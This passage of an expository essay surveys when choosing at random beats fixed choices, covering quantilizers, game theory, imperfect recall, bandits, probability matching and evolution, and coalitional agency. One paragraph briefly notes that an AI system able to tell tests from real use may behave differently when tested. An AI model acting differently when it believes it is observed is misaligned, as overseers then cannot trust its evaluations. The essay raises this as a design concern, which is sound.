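Carey used recordings of people playing as the trusted distribution and trained neural networks to imitate the runs with the highest rewards. By the designer's standard, the quantilizers beat the optimiser in all three games. They did substantially better than plain imitation only in Hopper with q = 0.01. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation, so Carey's summary that quantilization outperformed the baselines is too generous. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, where the hidden effect was always a harm. The networks only approximated the distribution that the theory assumes, and a small q may have made it harder to approximate, since the top 1 per cent of 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

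## When choosing at random is better than any fixed choice

A quantilizer chooses at random because its designers don't fully trust its utility function. For an agent that does trust its utilities and probabilities, tossing a coin looks pointless. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) gives the example of a driver approaching a stop sign at an empty junction. Stopping loses 1.1 units of utility in time and brake wear. Driving through loses nothing unless a police officer is watching, which has a probability of 0.1 and would mean a fine equivalent to 20 units. The expected loss from driving through is therefore 2 units, so the driver should stop. Tossing a fair coin to decide would give an expected loss of 1.55, halfway between the two.

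The same holds for any set of acts. If the agent takes act a with probability δ(a), the value of its random choice is

V(δ) = Σₐ δ(a) · EU(a)

This expression is linear in the probabilities, so it can't exceed the expected utility of the best act. When two acts tie for best, flipping a coin between them is just as good as taking either one.

Icard notes that the argument works for any measure of value that is convex, meaning a mixture of two options is never worth more than the weighted average of their separate values. Choosing at random can therefore be strictly better only when the measure isn't convex. That can happen if the agent has no single probability distribution, if someone else's behaviour depends on how predictable the agent is, or if the agent can't remember enough to carry out its preferred fixed plan.

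### An opponent who can predict the choice

Suppose a footballer taking a penalty is better at shooting to his left than to his right. His chance of scoring also depends on which way the goalkeeper dives (both directions are the kicker's):

| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 50% | 90% |
| Kicker shoots right | 90% | 30% |

If the goalkeeper can predict the shot, a kicker who always shoots left scores 50 per cent of the time, and one who always shoots right scores 30 per cent of the time. If the kicker instead chooses at random, shooting left with probability p, he scores with probability 0.9 − 0.4p when the goalkeeper dives left and 0.3 + 0.6p when the goalkeeper dives right. The two are equal at p = 0.6, where he scores 66 per cent of the time whichever way the goalkeeper dives. Choosing with a fair coin would guarantee him only 60 per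 cent, because the goalkeeper could always dive right, the kicker's weaker side.

Game theorists call a random choice among fixed options a mixed strategy. If the goalkeeper also dives left with probability 0.6, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. This is called a Nash equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and options has at least one such equilibrium if players may randomise. Professional footballers behave much as the theory predicts. *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) found that players were about equally successful whichever side they chose, and that their choices did not depend on their earlier ones.

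A coin is useful to a Bayesian kicker when he suspects that the goalkeeper can read his intentions. Otherwise, he can do just as well by picking a side. If he thinks the goalkeeper will dive left with probability 0.6, he scores 66 per cent of the time on either side. If he thinks the probability is 0.7, he should shoot right, which gives him a 72 per cent chance, against 62 per cent on the left. But if the goalkeeper can read his intentions, deciding to shoot left makes a dive to the left more likely. The linear formula then no longer applies, because it treats the goalkeeper's behaviour as independent of the kicker's strategy.

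### Hedging when the odds are unknown

An agent may also gain from a coin when nobody is trying to outguess it, if it judges acts by their worst-case expected utility. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and a woman wins £100 if she names the colour of the next ball. If the share of red balls is x, betting on red is worth £100x and betting on black £100(1 − x). Each could be worth nothing. If she tosses a fair coin to pick the colour, her expected winnings are

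½ · 100x + ½ · 100(1 − x) = £50

whatever x is. The worst-case rule therefore ranks the toss above both bets. The guarantee depends on timing, since someone who saw the coin land before filling the urn could make sure that she lost.

Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, objects that this preference doesn't last once she sees the result of the toss. If the result is to bet on red, her worst-case expectation is zero again, so she would like to toss the coin again. She would also rather not find out how it landed. An expected utility maximiser never has this problem, because it only agrees to toss a coin between acts it considers equally good.

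Her regret can be stronger if the options differ. One of Zollman's examples is a traveller choosing between a short journey with a tight connection and a longer, safer one. The chance of a delay is somewhere between 20 and 70 per cent. The short journey is worth 1 without a delay and 0 with one. Suppose the long journey is worth 0.7 with a delay but only 0.3 without one, because she will then wish she had taken the short one. The lowest expected value across that range of probabilities is 0.3 for the short journey, 0.38 for the long one and 0.44 for a coin toss between them. She tosses the coin, it picks the short journey, and she now wishes she had booked the long one.

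She can avoid this by treating the toss as binding, or by asking a friend to toss the coin and book the ticket without telling her the result. But if she binds herself, her choice depends on a plan she no longer prefers, as it did for the bettor at Ellsberg's urn who stuck to her original plan.

Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, argues that tossing a coin usually reduces regret, because people blame themselves less for an outcome that a coin picked. He imagines choosing between two restaurants, one worth 10 and the other 5, when a vague memory makes one of them 51 per cent likely to be the better one. Going to that one has an expected value of 7.55, while a coin toss has 7.5, so the toss is worthwhile if it reduces regret by more than 0.05. This regret is a feeling, unlike the traveller's, which followed from her decision rule. Shao's argument is also compatible with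 the linearity argument, because if people feel better about an outcome when a coin picked it, then tossing the coin is a separate option with its own payoffs, not just a mixture of the others.

### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the best-known case in which an agent needs randomness because it forgets. *The Absent-Minded Driver*, an online essay, discusses a version in which a man is driving home along a road with two identical intersections. He gets 0 if he exits at the first, 4 if he exits at the second, and 1 if he drives past both. At an intersection, he can't tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

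With a normal memory, he would continue once and then exit, for a payoff of 4. Without one, he must follow the same rule at both intersections. Always exiting yields 0 and always continuing yields 1. If he continues with probability p each time, his expected payoff is

p² · 1 + p(1 − p) · 4 = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

The formula contains p², so it isn't linear, and the usual argument against randomising fails. The driver gains only if he randomises separately at each intersection. If he tossed one coin before leaving and used the result for the whole journey, he would be choosing between "always exit" and "always continue", and could never expect more than 1. By tossing again at each intersection, he sometimes continues and then exits, which neither fixed rule allows. As *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) notes,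 a single agent with perfect recall, meaning one that forgets nothing, can't gain by randomising. The game theorist Harold Kuhn showed that such an agent's random choices along the way are equivalent to picking a complete plan at random in advance, and a random mixture of plans can't do better than the best plan in it.

Piccione and Rubinstein thought they had also found a paradox. Suppose the driver sets off with p = 2/3 and then reaches an intersection. He always reaches the first one and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so he may reason that he is at the first with probability 3/5 and at the second with probability 2/5. If he could now pick a new p for this intersection and any later one, his expected payoff would be

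3/5 · (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 · (4 − 3p)

which is highest at p = 1/3. He seems to have a reason to abandon the best plan although he has learned nothing unexpected.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry denied that there was any inconsistency. On their analysis, the driver controls only what he does at the intersection he is at, and must take his behaviour at the other one as given. If he continues now, he expects 2 if he is at the first intersection (because he will exit at the second with probability 1/3 and continue with probability 2/3) and 1 if he is at the second. He is at the first with probability 3/5, so he expects 3/5 · 2 + 2/5 · 1 = 1.6 from continuing and 2/5 · 4 = 1.6 from exiting. Since these are equal, he has no reason to depart from his plan or to regret how the coin lands.

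Zollman calls the driver example perhaps the strongest argument for randomising so far, but he still sees a conflict between planning and acting. In his version, the payoffs are 0, 3 and 1, and the best plan is to turn off with probability 1/4, which is worth 9/8 at the start. He calculates that a driver who reaches a turning would expect 9/7 from turning off at once, and concludes that she would prefer that to keeping to her plan. But the plan is also worth 9/7 at that point. The 9/8 is the wrong comparison because it is the plan's value before she leaves, when she might still take the first turning. The conflict is real only if she can change her behaviour at both turnings at once.

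Such problems soon become hard to solve. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that a forgetful agent's expected utility is always a polynomial in its action probabilities, as the driver's is. Maximizing such a polynomial is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every large problem. They generated 61 test problems, and a leading commercial solver could finish only tiny ones. They therefore looked for strategies that the agent couldn't improve by small adjustments. Regret matching, a family of algorithms that had already worked well in poker programs, found these much faster than standard gradient methods, often by orders of magnitude.

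Designers sometimes want an AI system to forget, even though machines can have plenty of reliable memory. Tests in a simulated world are a poor guide to how a system will behave in the real one if it can tell the two apart, so it shouldn't know whether it has already been tested. Tewolde and colleagues also mention a medical system that looks for blood donors, which people might trust only if it deletes what it learns about those it turns down. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives Vincent Conitzer's example of a driving assistant that takes over when the human makes a serious error. It has to judge how good the driver is in general, but it isn't allowed to store any information about them.

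### Icard's argument from limited memory

Icard thinks there are only two good reasons to randomise. One is that an agent that has run out of time to think should take the best option it has found, even if that means tossing a coin. He calls this reason banal, but it applies to the penalty kicker, who can't work out a reliable probability for the goalkeeper's dive in time. It is compatible with the physicist Edwin Jaynes's view that for every random method there is a better one that isn't random but takes more thought.

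The other reason is limited memory, which more thought doesn't fix. Suppose an agent watches repeated tosses of a coin that lands heads either 99 or 90 per cent of the time, with both equally likely beforehand. After each toss, it guesses which coin it is watching. Its memory has only two states, enough to store its current guess and nothing else. The best fixed rule is to guess "99" until the first tail and "90" from then on. After 100 tosses, an agent following this rule is right about 68 per cent of the time. After 500, it does barely better than chance, because by then even the 99 per cent coin has almost certainly landed tails at least once.

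In 1970 Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover showed how randomness improves on this. The agent still switches to "90" when it sees a tail, but whenever it sees a head after that, it returns to "99" with a probability of about 0.034. If the coin really is the 99 per cent one, the agent leaves the right guess with probability 0.01 per toss and comes back to it with probability 0.99 × 0.034 ≈ 0.033. In the long run, it is right for a share of

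0.033 / (0.033 + 0.01) ≈ 77 per cent

of the time. For the 90 per cent coin, the share is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.03), which is also about 77 per cent. No fixed two-state rule can do this, so no mixture of such rules can either. An agent with enough memory to count the tails would do better still, without any randomness.

Memory also changes what a driver should do at stop signs. Suppose he will meet 35 of them, and brake wear builds up so that stopping K times costs 1.1ᴷ. If he can count, he should stop 32 times and drive through three, at an expected cost of about 27.1. If he remembers nothing, he can always stop, at a cost of 28.1, or never stop, at an expected cost of 70. Driving through each sign with probability 0.1 lowers his expected cost to about 27.4, which recovers about 0.7 of the 1.0 he lost by forgetting.

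Icard's last example is a restaurant owner who wants to know how many different people visited in a year but has no room to list them. She can randomly pick a function that assigns each person a number between 0 and 1, and store only the smallest number so far. A returning customer gets the same number as before, so repeat visits change nothing. With n different customers, the smallest number will be around 1/n, so if it is 0.001, she estimates about a thousand customers. One run gives only a rough answer, but no fixed method that uses so little memory can come close for every sequence of customers.

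His general claim is that, for a given number of memory states, there are random behaviours that no fixed rule of the same size, or mixture of such rules, can produce. Whether any of these behaviours is useful depends on the task. The claim is about memory rather than speed. Most computer scientists now think that randomness doesn't make otherwise infeasible problems solvable in a reasonable time.

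Icard assumes that the agent gets random numbers without using any of its memory. This is reasonable for a person who can flip a coin. But a program that generates its own pseudorandom numbers has to store the generator's state, and a two-state agent has no room for it. Unless the randomness comes from outside, the generator may use the memory that choosing at random saves on the task.

### Being unpredictable without a coin

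Zollman also doubts whether a player facing an opponent needs to randomise. A penalty kicker wants the goalkeeper to be uncertain about the shot, but gains nothing from being uncertain himself.

A simple poker game shows why a player might choose at random. Both players put in a dollar. The first gets a hidden card with a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the second has a face-up card of 0.5. The first player may bet two dollars, which the second must match or give up the pot. If the first player's card is above 0.5, he should bet. If it is below 0.5, he can win only by bluffing, which he should do half the time. A third of his bets are then bluffs, and the second player, who risks two dollars to win four, just breaks even by matching them.

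Instead of tossing a coin whenever his card is low, the first player could bluff whenever it is below 0.25 and never when it is between 0.25 and 0.5. His opponent can't see the card, so this fixed rule is just as hard to exploit. Richard Bellman and David Blackwell made this point for a more general game in 1949. John Harsanyi later showed that in most games, slight differences in payoffs, known only to the player concerned, can make players' choices as unpredictable to their opponents as a coin toss would. Palacios-Huerta's footballers may therefore have had private reasons for each shot, and statistics on where they aimed can't show whether any of them chose at random.

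An agent with a good prior and a full memory doesn't need to choose at random, even if it needs to be unpredictable, which strengthens the Bayesian case against randomizing. Icard gives an example from experimental design. An experimenter has to split four patients into two pairs for a trial. Two of the patients have some trait, and she is sure that nothing else about them could affect the result. She should put one patient with the trait in each group. If she drew the groups at random, there would be a one in three chance that both would land in the same group and spoil the comparison.

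Experimenters usually randomise trials because few can be sure they have thought of every trait that matters, so most have no good prior over the possible confounders. They also have to convince people who suspect them of giving the new drug to the healthiest patients. Poker players have similar reasons to randomise. Annie Duke found that one rival, Erik Seidel, adapted to her play faster than she could adapt to his, so she adopted a strategy that limited how much he could exploit her, and beat him.

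### Random exploration in machine learning

Learning systems also often randomise to find out about options they would otherwise ignore. For example, an agent might face a bandit with two arms and know from long experience that arm A pays £1 with probability 0.6. Nobody has tried arm B, and the agent considers every payout probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. B's expected payout is therefore £0.50, compared with £0.60 for A. An agent that always pulled the arm with the higher expected payout would pull A forever and never discover whether B was better.

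William Thompson proposed a simple remedy in 1933. Before each pull, the agent draws one possible payout probability for each arm from its current beliefs, and then pulls the arm with the higher draw. As a result, it pulls each arm exactly as often as it believes that arm to be the best. At the start, B beats A if its draw exceeds 0.6, so the agent tries B with probability 0.4. It then updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

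| Results from arm B so far | Expected payout of B | Probability of pulling B next |
|---|---|---|
| None | £0.50 | 40% |
| One win | £0.67 | 64% |
| One loss | £0.33 | 16% |
| Two losses | £0.25 | 6.4% |

The agent gradually stops choosing B if B does badly and switches to it if B does well. This method, called Thompson sampling, doesn't require planning ahead.

The randomness is a convenience here, because an agent that knows how many pulls remain can calculate the best plan, which never requires a random choice. With three pulls left, it should stay with A, for an expected £1.80, because trying B first and then playing as well as possible is worth only about £1.78. With four pulls left, trying B first is worth about £2.43, against £2.40 for staying with A. Thompson sampling averages only about £2.33 over the same four pulls, which is worse than never trying B, because it doesn't adjust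 for how little time is left to use what it learns.

Calculating the best plan quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of arms and pulls grows. Even then, an agent can explore without randomness by adding a bonus to each arm's estimated payout, larger for arms it has tried less, and pulling the arm with the highest total. Such rules also learn which arm is best over a long run. But Thompson sampling has a practical advantage when a system must make many choices before any results arrive. If thousands of visitors come to a website at once, for example, the bonus rule would show them all the same page, whereas Thompson sampling would spread them across different pages.

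An agent needs to choose at random if an opponent sets the payouts and knows the agent's rule. If the rule is fixed, the opponent can predict each pull and make that arm pay nothing while the other pays £1. The agent is then in the same position as the penalty kicker whose shot the goalkeeper can predict.

### Forgetful optimisers

Limited memory can also make choices random without anyone intending it. *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2025) models a person who recalls a random set of past experiences each time she makes a decision. She recalls k experiences on average, however long she has lived. She treats them as her only experiences, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

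Suppose she decides each day whether to go to the gym. Going has a small cost and makes her feel much better one time in five, which is enough to make it worthwhile. But she isn't convinced of this in advance, and goes only if she can recall at least one good visit. If she goes on a fraction α of days, she recalls 0.2kα good visits on average, and the chance of recalling none is e^(−0.2kα). Her habits settle down when

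α = 1 − e^(−0.2kα)

With k = 10, the solution is α ≈ 0.8, so she skips about one day in five, although going every day would be better. This assumes that she occasionally goes by accident, which keeps her from getting stuck at never going. As k grows, she skips fewer days.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that when such a person's behaviour settles down, her choices fit a random utility model, even though her tastes never change. Random utility models are the standard economic description of someone whose tastes seem to vary from one occasion to the next. Fudenberg's model also predicts that reminders will most help people who seldom go, because regular visitors usually remember a good visit without one. In a field study by Giacomo Calzolari and Mattia Nardotto, reminders raised attendance by 27 per cent among people who had gone less often than the median, and had no measurable effect on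 the rest.

Unlike the absent-minded driver, this woman gains nothing from the randomness in her behaviour. For any set of memories, she always takes the one act that maximises her expected utility. An observer who recorded only what she did each day could wrongly conclude that she had no settled preference about the gym, or that she was tossing a weighted coin.

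## Why natural selection can favour random behaviour

If a coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time and you win a prize for each correct guess, you should always guess heads. Many people instead guess heads about 75 per cent of the time and tails the rest, a habit that psychologists call probability matching. Their chance of being right is

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

so compared with always guessing heads they lose one prize in every eight tosses. None of the earlier reasons for randomising seems to apply. Nobody is trying to outguess them, they can learn the odds by watching, and they only have to remember which side comes up more often.

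Researchers have also reported probability matching in ants, bees, fish and pigeons. In *The Origin of Behavior*, Brennan and Lo (2011) suggest that the behaviour has a common and ancient origin and give a model in which natural selection produces it.

### A model with sun and rain

In the model, each individual lives for one period, chooses between A and B, leaves some offspring and dies. An individual of type f chooses A with probability f. Its offspring inherit f, but each makes its own choice. The individuals don't learn or reason, and needn't have brains.

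*An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) gives the example of animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. The weather is sunny with probability 0.75 and rainy otherwise. In sunny weather, each nest in the valley produces 3 offspring, while the heat kills any offspring on the plateau. In rainy weather, each nest on the plateau produces 3 offspring, while the valley floods and nests there produce none.

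Suppose first that all the animals have the same weather. In a large population of type f, a fraction f nests in the valley, so the population multiplies by 3f in a sunny generation and by 3(1 − f) in a rainy one. Over many generations, about three quarters of these factors will be 3f. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the average growth per generation approaches

μ(f) = 0.75 ln(3f) + 0.25 ln(3(1 − f))

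The slope of this function is 0.75/f − 0.25/(1 − f), which is zero at f = 0.75. There μ is about 0.536, so the population multiplies by e^0.536 ≈ 1.71 per generation. No other type grows as fast in the long run:

| Probability of choosing the valley | Average offspring per individual | Population after 6 sunny and 2 rainy generations, starting from 1 | Long-run growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
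| 1 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 35 | 1.56 |
| 0.75 | 1.875 | 73 | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 26 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

The type that always chooses the valley has the most offspring on average, but it dies out the first time it rains. After 14 generations, its expected population is about 85,000 times its initial size, entirely because of the 1.8 per cent chance that it hasn't rained yet. The type with f = 0.2 also averages more than one offspring per individual, but it still dwindles.

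Brennan and Lo simulated 25 generations, starting with ten individuals of each of five types. By generation 13 there were almost 16 million animals of the type that always chose the valley, compared with 31,149 probability matchers. The valley type died out in the next generation, and by the end there were 174 million matchers and 7 million of the next most common type. The comparison was less fair than it looks, because the simulation must have given each type its own sequence of weather. The matchers more than doubled in the generation when the valley type died out, which could not have happened in rain. The formula for μ(f) doesn't depend on the simulation, though.

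Exact matching is best only when the wrong choice is fatal. If a nest in the wrong place still produced half an offspring on average, the best f would be 0.85. If it produced one, the best type would always choose the valley. In general, if x_A and x_B are the numbers of offspring from the two choices, selection favours a mixture when

E[x_A / x_B] > 1 and E[x_B / x_A] > 1

Both can hold at once if each choice is sometimes much better than the other. Otherwise, one fixed choice wins.

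### Shared and individual risk

Now suppose that each animal has its own weather, perhaps because the nests are far apart. In a large population, about three quarters of the animals have sun in every generation, so a population of type f multiplies each time by

2.25f + 0.75(1 − f)

This growth factor is linear in f and highest at f = 1. The type that always chooses the valley multiplies by 2.25 per generation, while the matchers multiply by only 1.875. Many animals in the valley still lose their offspring to floods, but they never all do so in the same generation.

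In general, selection favours the type with the highest average logarithm of growth when everyone shares the same risk, and the type with the most offspring on average when the risks are independent. Brennan and Lo also prove that when both kinds of risk are present, the average effect of individual luck is added to the outcome of each choice. For example, suppose that luck that differs from nest to nest gives every animal one extra offspring on average, whatever the weather. The best probability of choosing the valley then rises from 0.75 to about 0.92, because rain no longer wipes out the animals that nest there.

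Bet-hedging means giving up some offspring on average in return for less variation between generations. Many desert plants do it by producing seeds that don't all germinate in the same year, so that one drought can't kill them all. An organism can also hedge without randomness, by always making the safer choice. If one choice always leaves 3 offspring and the other leaves 2 or 4 with equal probability, both average 3. But if everyone who makes the risky choice gets the same result in a given generation, a good and a bad generation together multiply the population by 2 × 4 = 8, while two safe ones multiply it by 3 × 3 = 9.

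### Irrational behaviour as adaptation

The animal on the plateau may seem irrational, because it will have only 0.75 offspring on average, when it could have had 2.25 in the valley. William Cooper and Robert Kaplan studied such "adaptive coin-flipping" in 1982 and regarded it as a form of altruism, because the individual seems to give up offspring for the good of the population.

In 1999 the biologist Alan Grafen offered a different interpretation, in which what matters is how many offspring an individual has relative to the rest of the population. In a population of matchers, numbers multiply by 2.25 in sun and by 0.75 in rain. An animal's expected success relative to this growth is therefore

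Valley: 0.75 × 3 / 2.25 = 1

Plateau: 0.25 × 3 / 0.75 = 1

Three offspring are a larger share of the next generation after rain, when most other animals have none. This exactly makes up for rain being less common. An animal on the plateau therefore sacrifices nothing if its success is measured by its share of the next generation. This explains the behaviour better than altruism does, because it shows why selection doesn't remove the animals that choose the plateau.

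So selection favours the type whose lineage grows fastest, even though individuals of that type don't maximise their expected number of offspring. In this model, there isn't one best action for each individual, but the winning type still maximises a single quantity, the growth rate of its lineage. No animal has to represent that rate or try to increase it.

The phrase "irrational behavior as adaptation" comes from the subtitle of a later paper, *Variety Is the Spice of Life* (Brennan, Lo and Zhang, 2017), where it has another meaning. The paper defines rational behaviour as whatever makes a type grow fastest in its current environment. By that definition, probability matching is rational in the nesting example. The irrational individuals are mutants that are badly suited to present conditions but may flourish if conditions change.

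In their simplest case, the environment alternates between two regimes, and only one of two behaviours produces any offspring in each. If a fraction ε of offspring mutate to the other behaviour, only that fraction can reproduce after a change of regime. In every other generation, the population loses a fraction ε to useless mutations. Over a full cycle of T generations with two changes, the mutation rate therefore contributes a factor of

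ε² (1 − ε)^(T − 2)

which is highest at ε = 2/T. If each regime lasts 20 generations, the best mutation rate is 1 in 20. When the same behaviour does well in both regimes, the best rate can be zero. "Irrational" here just means unsuited to the present environment, and it doesn't imply that anyone has made a mistake.

### The cost of intelligence

The animals described so far choose without knowing anything about the coming weather. In their 2012 paper, Brennan and Lo define intelligence as a positive correlation between an individual's choices and what turns out to be best for it. Let I be 1 if an animal chooses the valley and 0 if it chooses the plateau. When each animal has its own weather, its expected number of offspring is

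f · E[x_A] + (1 − f) · E[x_B] + Cov(I, x_A − x_B)

The covariance is zero for an animal that guesses and positive for one that can partly foresee the weather. An animal with perfect foresight always has 3 offspring. It nests in the valley whenever the weather will be sunny, which is 75 per cent of the time. Someone who recorded only its choices could easily mistake it for an animal matching probabilities at random.

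Foresight may require a larger brain or more time spent watching the sky, and so reduce the number of offspring. Suppose that perfect foresight reduces the number by 0.9, and foresight that is right 90 per cent of the time reduces it by 0.3. The perfect forecaster then has 2.1 offspring on average and the imperfect one has 2.4. An animal that always nests in the valley has 2.25, so selection favours imperfect foresight. If imperfect foresight reduced the number by more than 0.45, selection would instead favour always nesting in the valley.

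Brennan and Lo describe the result as satisficing and as an evolutionary basis for Simon's bounded rationality. But selection in this model favours the level of intelligence with the highest growth rate once the drawbacks of intelligence are counted, not just one that is good enough. That is closer to Lieder and Griffiths's resource rationality, with evolution doing the optimising. Brennan and Lo also expect different levels of intelligence to coexist when they produce the same growth rate.

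### Testing the model on people

If people inherited a tendency to randomise from ancestors who faced shared risks, they should randomise more when a wrong choice brings nothing than when it brings something. Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021) tested this in *To maximize or randomize?* with volunteers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each participant guessed 200 times whether a computer would show a picture of Angelina Jolie or Brad Pitt. One star appeared 70 per cent of the time, but nobody told the participants the odds.

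Participants earned two virtual dollars, worth 5 cents each, for a correct guess. For a wrong guess, some earned nothing and others earned one virtual dollar. An expected utility maximiser who knew the odds would always guess the more common star in either case. If the payoffs were numbers of offspring and the risk were shared, selection in Brennan and Lo's model would favour guessing that star 70 per cent of the time when a wrong guess earned nothing, and every time when it earned a dollar.

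Lo and colleagues recruited 82 people, excluded 7 who seemed inattentive, and left out everyone's first 50 guesses to allow for learning. As they had predicted, participants who earned nothing for a wrong guess chose the more common star less often (p = 0.022 after correcting for the similarity of each person's guesses). But neither group behaved exactly as the model predicts. Over the whole game, the median participant guessed 129 pictures correctly, between the 116 expected from exact matching and the 140 expected from always choosing the more common star.

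This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. The test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.044. Ordinary incentives can't easily explain the result, because people who earned nothing for a wrong guess lost twice as much by matching. But the higher stakes might have made them look harder for a pattern in the pictures. There was no pattern, but 44 per cent of participants thought they had found one, and these participants randomised more than the others. One of them switched to Jolie whenever Pitt had appeared at least six times in a row. The effect of the payoffs showed up only among people who said they had used a strategy. Participants who had taken a class in probability or statistics also randomised more, perhaps because they were trying to beat the game.

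The connection with evolution is also indirect. Each participant saw a separate sequence of pictures, so the risk was individual. Brennan and Lo's model favours always guessing the more common star under individual risk. Lo and colleagues suggest that people apply preferences that evolved under shared risks to situations where those preferences don't fit. They acknowledge that payments of around 20 dollars are unlikely to affect how many children anyone has.

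Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (*Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, 2022) favour the explanation that people match because they are looking for patterns. In earlier studies, people matched less when told that the sequence was random, and those who matched did better when there really was a pattern to find. Saldana and colleagues gave similar tasks to adult humans and Guinea baboons. With two options, people matched or chose the better option somewhat more often than matching would require. With three options, where patterns are harder to find, they came closer to always choosing the best one. The baboons mostly chose the best option in both versions. When the experimenters let them correct a wrong answer and still get the food, some baboons turned to even easier habits, such as always touching the same part of the screen.

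Young children also tend to match less than adults do. Brennan and Lo's model doesn't by itself explain why adults match when children and baboons don't, or why a third option makes a difference. Pattern-seeking isn't a full explanation either, since people still match when they see only a summary of past outcomes and make all their predictions at once. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* (2017) instead emphasises that people keep trying the poorer option and give extra weight to recent outcomes. According to *Does Explicit Expectation Really Affect Preparation?* (2012), the psychologist Charles Gallistel has suggested that matching is a built-in policy for changing environments, because it keeps an animal sampling all its options.

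These accounts explain what happens in a person's head, while Brennan and Lo explain why such a tendency might have spread, so both could be right. But if people match because they expect patterns or changing odds, we don't need to assume that their ancestors faced shared risks to explain it. The pattern-seeking account currently fits the evidence from humans and other primates better.

### How animals regulate their own unpredictability

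An animal being chased has the same reason to be unpredictable as a penalty kicker. Male house flies chase females in flight, and if a female always turned the same way, a male could anticipate the turn and intercept her. Paolo Domenici and colleagues found in 2008 that cockroaches run from a threat at one of several preferred angles to it. A predator that knows these angles might still not know which one the cockroach will take.

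Animals can also learn how variable to be. In 1985 Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer rewarded pigeons for pecking two keys in sequences that differed from their recent ones, and the pigeons learned to vary their sequences. When the rewards no longer depended on variation, the birds varied much less. This suggests the variability was not just a failure to control their movements.

In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007), Björn Brembs and his colleagues looked for the source of such variability in fruit flies. They tethered each fly inside a uniform white drum, where it had nothing to react to, and recorded its attempts to turn. The flies turned spontaneously, and the timing of their turns fitted a nonlinear system, in which tiny differences can grow into large ones, rather than simple random noise. A fly has to dodge unpredictably but land reliably. Brembs and his colleagues argue that animals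 need variability that their brains control, so that evolution can adjust the balance between reliable and unpredictable behaviour.

None of this shows that animals are truly random, since a nonlinear system can be fully deterministic and still be impossible to predict in practice. *Willed action, free will, and the stochastic neurodynamics of decision-making* (2012) calls the brain partly non-deterministic because neurons fire at random times, so an animal may respond differently to the same situation. This describes neurons statistically and leaves open whether their firing has hidden causes. Paul Glimcher likewise concluded in *Indeterminacy in Brain and Behavior* (2005), a review of research in psychology, economics and neuroscience, that it was not yet clear whether behaviour is indeterminate in any deeper sense.

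Behaviour doesn't have to be truly random for natural selection to favour it. The female house fly only has to be unpredictable to the male behind her. In the nesting example, the animals don't have to be unpredictable at all, as long as their choices differ and don't depend on the coming weather. If every fourth egg hatched into an animal that nested on the plateau, and the other three into animals that nested in the valley, the lineage would grow just as fast as one whose members chose at random.

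## Agents as coalitions of competing parts

A single mind may contain parts with conflicting goals. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky described intelligence as the product of many small processes, none of them intelligent alone. In a child playing with blocks, one process, Builder, makes the tower taller, while another, Wrecker, tries to knock it down. Both belong to a larger process, Play, which competes with others such as Eat and Sleep. If Builder and Wrecker stay deadlocked for long, Play weakens and Eat may take over.

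The psychiatrist George Ainslie divided the mind by time instead. He argued that people value a reward of size A, delayed by D, at roughly A/(1 + kD), which falls steeply at first and then levels off as the delay grows. Suppose k is 1, with delays measured in days, and a man values an evening's drinking at 60 and feeling well the next day at 100 when neither is delayed. The day before, drinking is worth 30 to him and feeling well 33, so he plans to stay sober. When the evening comes, drinking is worth 60 and feeling well only 50, so he drinks.

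Ainslie saw this as a bargaining problem between present and future selves. Tonight's self wants to drink and wants all the later selves to abstain, but if he drinks tonight, he has less reason to expect them to abstain. If he treats tonight's choice as a choice for the whole week, seven evenings of drinking are worth about 156 to him and seven good mornings about 172, so he stays sober.

### Ngo's proposal

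Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, set out in 2025 to turn this old idea into a mathematical theory. In coalitional agency, an agent consists of subagents that compete, bargain and vote, and each subagent may consist of smaller ones. A subagent is a cluster of beliefs and goals that are roughly consistent with each other. Under a strict standard of consistency, a subagent might contain only someone's beliefs and desires about one object, while under a looser standard it might be a whole ideology.

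Ngo admires active inference, which treats goals as stubborn beliefs, but thinks it doesn't explain how goals within one agent might try to outmanoeuvre each other. The biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal, so he expects any goal that can learn from experience to develop ways to win these conflicts. He also wants the theory to be "scale-free", applying equally to parts of a person, whole people, companies and countries. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he expects evidence from economics, sociology and politics to improve technical work on AI alignment if the principles of agency are scale-free.

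His earlier essay *Coalitional agency* starts from the problem of keeping a goal when one's concepts change. A medieval believer whose highest goal is to get his soul into heaven may later conclude that there are no souls. He could drop the goal or adapt it, for example by trying to avoid torture while alive. The essay treats such changes as the result of bargaining. It assumes that an agent's goals behave like subagents aware of their own situation, and that they bargain with a further goal of making the whole set simpler and more systematic. Outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining position but don't dominate, so an unsophisticated subagent can keep influence it secured early, as childhood goals do in adults.

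It is unclear what would make such bargains binding, since a later self can always break them. The essay suggests that by breaking its past self's promises, an agent gives its future self a reason to do the same, which is close to Ainslie's account of the drinker.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the cakes

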